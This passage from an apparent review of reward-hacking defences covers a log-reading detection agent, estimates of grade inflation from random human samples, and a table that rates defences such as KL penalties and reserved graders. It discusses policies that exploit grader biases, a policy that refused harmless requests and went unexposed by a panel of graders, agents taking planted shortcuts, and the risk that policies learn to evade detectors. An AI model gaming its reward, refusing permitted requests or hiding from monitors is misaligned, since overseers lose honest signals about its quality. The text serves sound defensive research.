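Wang and colleagues had more success with a detection agent that reads the training log. The agent has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores at each step, but not to the separate quality score or the identity of the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, proposes a habit that might explain the rising scores, measures how often it appears and narrows down when it began to spread.

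In the six CHERRL runs with reward hacking, the best version of the agent placed the onset of hacking an average of 20 steps from the reference step. Most of the error came from one run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301, though 383 was still within the range produced by the team's different thresholds. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

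All six runs contained reward hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent raises false alarms. Wang and colleagues could measure this by running it on their two settings where the policy never learned to exploit the bonus. The agent also compares early answers with late ones, so finding where hacking began in a finished log is easier than detecting it as it begins.

Nobody trained a policy to evade this agent, a gap that would matter if developers put its alerts into the reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) takes a related approach, using signals inside the reward model as part of the training signal. The hard test for any such method is whether the policy stops hacking or learns to hack in ways the detector misses.

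### Estimating inflation from human verdicts

Developers can use a small random sample of human scores to estimate how much a large set of grades overstates quality. Suppose a run ends with 20,000 answers whose grades average 8.2 out of 10. The developer picks 200 at random, has people score them on the same scale without seeing the grades, and subtracts each human score from the corresponding grade.

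Suppose the differences average 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is

1.5 / √200 ≈ 0.11

The 95% margin of error is about 0.21 points, so the average difference across all 20,000 answers is probably between 0.7 and 1.1. People would have given these answers about 7.3 on average. If human scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, an estimate of that average made without the grades would have a standard error of 0.18. The grades make the estimate more precise because they partly track the human scores, even though they are too high.

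Some of the 0.9 points may reflect people using the scale more strictly than the grader, so the developer needs a second sample of answers from before training. If the difference was 0.5 points then, it has grown by 0.4, with a margin of about 0.3 if the spread was the same. Provided the human scores have not risen too, this growth is reasonable evidence of reward hacking but a poor estimate of its size. At five minutes per answer, the two samples would take about 33 hours to read.

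People will find more faults if they concentrate on suspicious answers, but their findings will no longer represent the whole set. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used two models to judge whether AI agents had exploited shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. The models agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs. People had also labelled 23 of the runs on which the models agreed, and the models matched the human label in only 18 of them. The human labels concentrated on difficult cases, so the paper rightly does not treat 18 out of 23 as an estimate of overall accuracy.

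Random sampling within groups lets people check flagged answers at a higher rate and still estimate the average difference across all answers. Suppose a reserved grader flags 2,000 of the 20,000 answers, and people read a random 100 of the flagged answers and a random 100 of the rest. If the average difference is 3.6 points for the flagged answers and 0.6 for the rest, the overall estimate is 0.1 × 3.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.9. Averaging all 200 differences without weighting them would give 2.1.

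Even a sample of 200 answers will probably miss a fault that occurs in one in 1,000. Readers also need time and sources to check facts, since they may share the grader's biases.

### The strongest test of each defence

| Defence | What it assumes | Strongest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the grader | The training attacks resemble what a policy will find | Reduced reward hacking when policies trained against hardened reward models; training on one attack often failed against others |
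| Random prompts | The prompts do not share a bias | BITE still gained 1.77 points when it searched against them |
| Rewriting before grading | The rewriter removes style and keeps substance | Removed most of BITE's average gain from finished answers; no search against the rewriting |
| Style control | The list of features covers the bias | Failed to remove most of BITE's gain |
| KL penalty | Good policies lie close to the starting model | Prevented one collapse in maths training, but other policies still hacked their graders |
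| Gradient regularisation | Exploits are more fragile than good answers | Beat a KL penalty in maths training with a grader, as measured by a program; not tested on a known style bias |
| Rubric dropout | Exploits depend on a few criteria | Slowed the fall in the reference score over two passes through the data but did not stop it |
| Panel or reserved grader | The graders do not share the exploited error | Failed to expose a policy that refused harmless requests |
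| Exposure audit or fuzzing | The list of patterns includes the weakness | Exposure predicted the first exploit in nine of ten further runs, all with planted patterns |
| Detection agent | The exploit visibly changes the answers over time | Located the onset in six runs with planted biases; no test on runs without hacking |
| Random human sample | People can recognise the fault | Sampling error is easy to calculate; no test here on a policy that has learned to persuade people |
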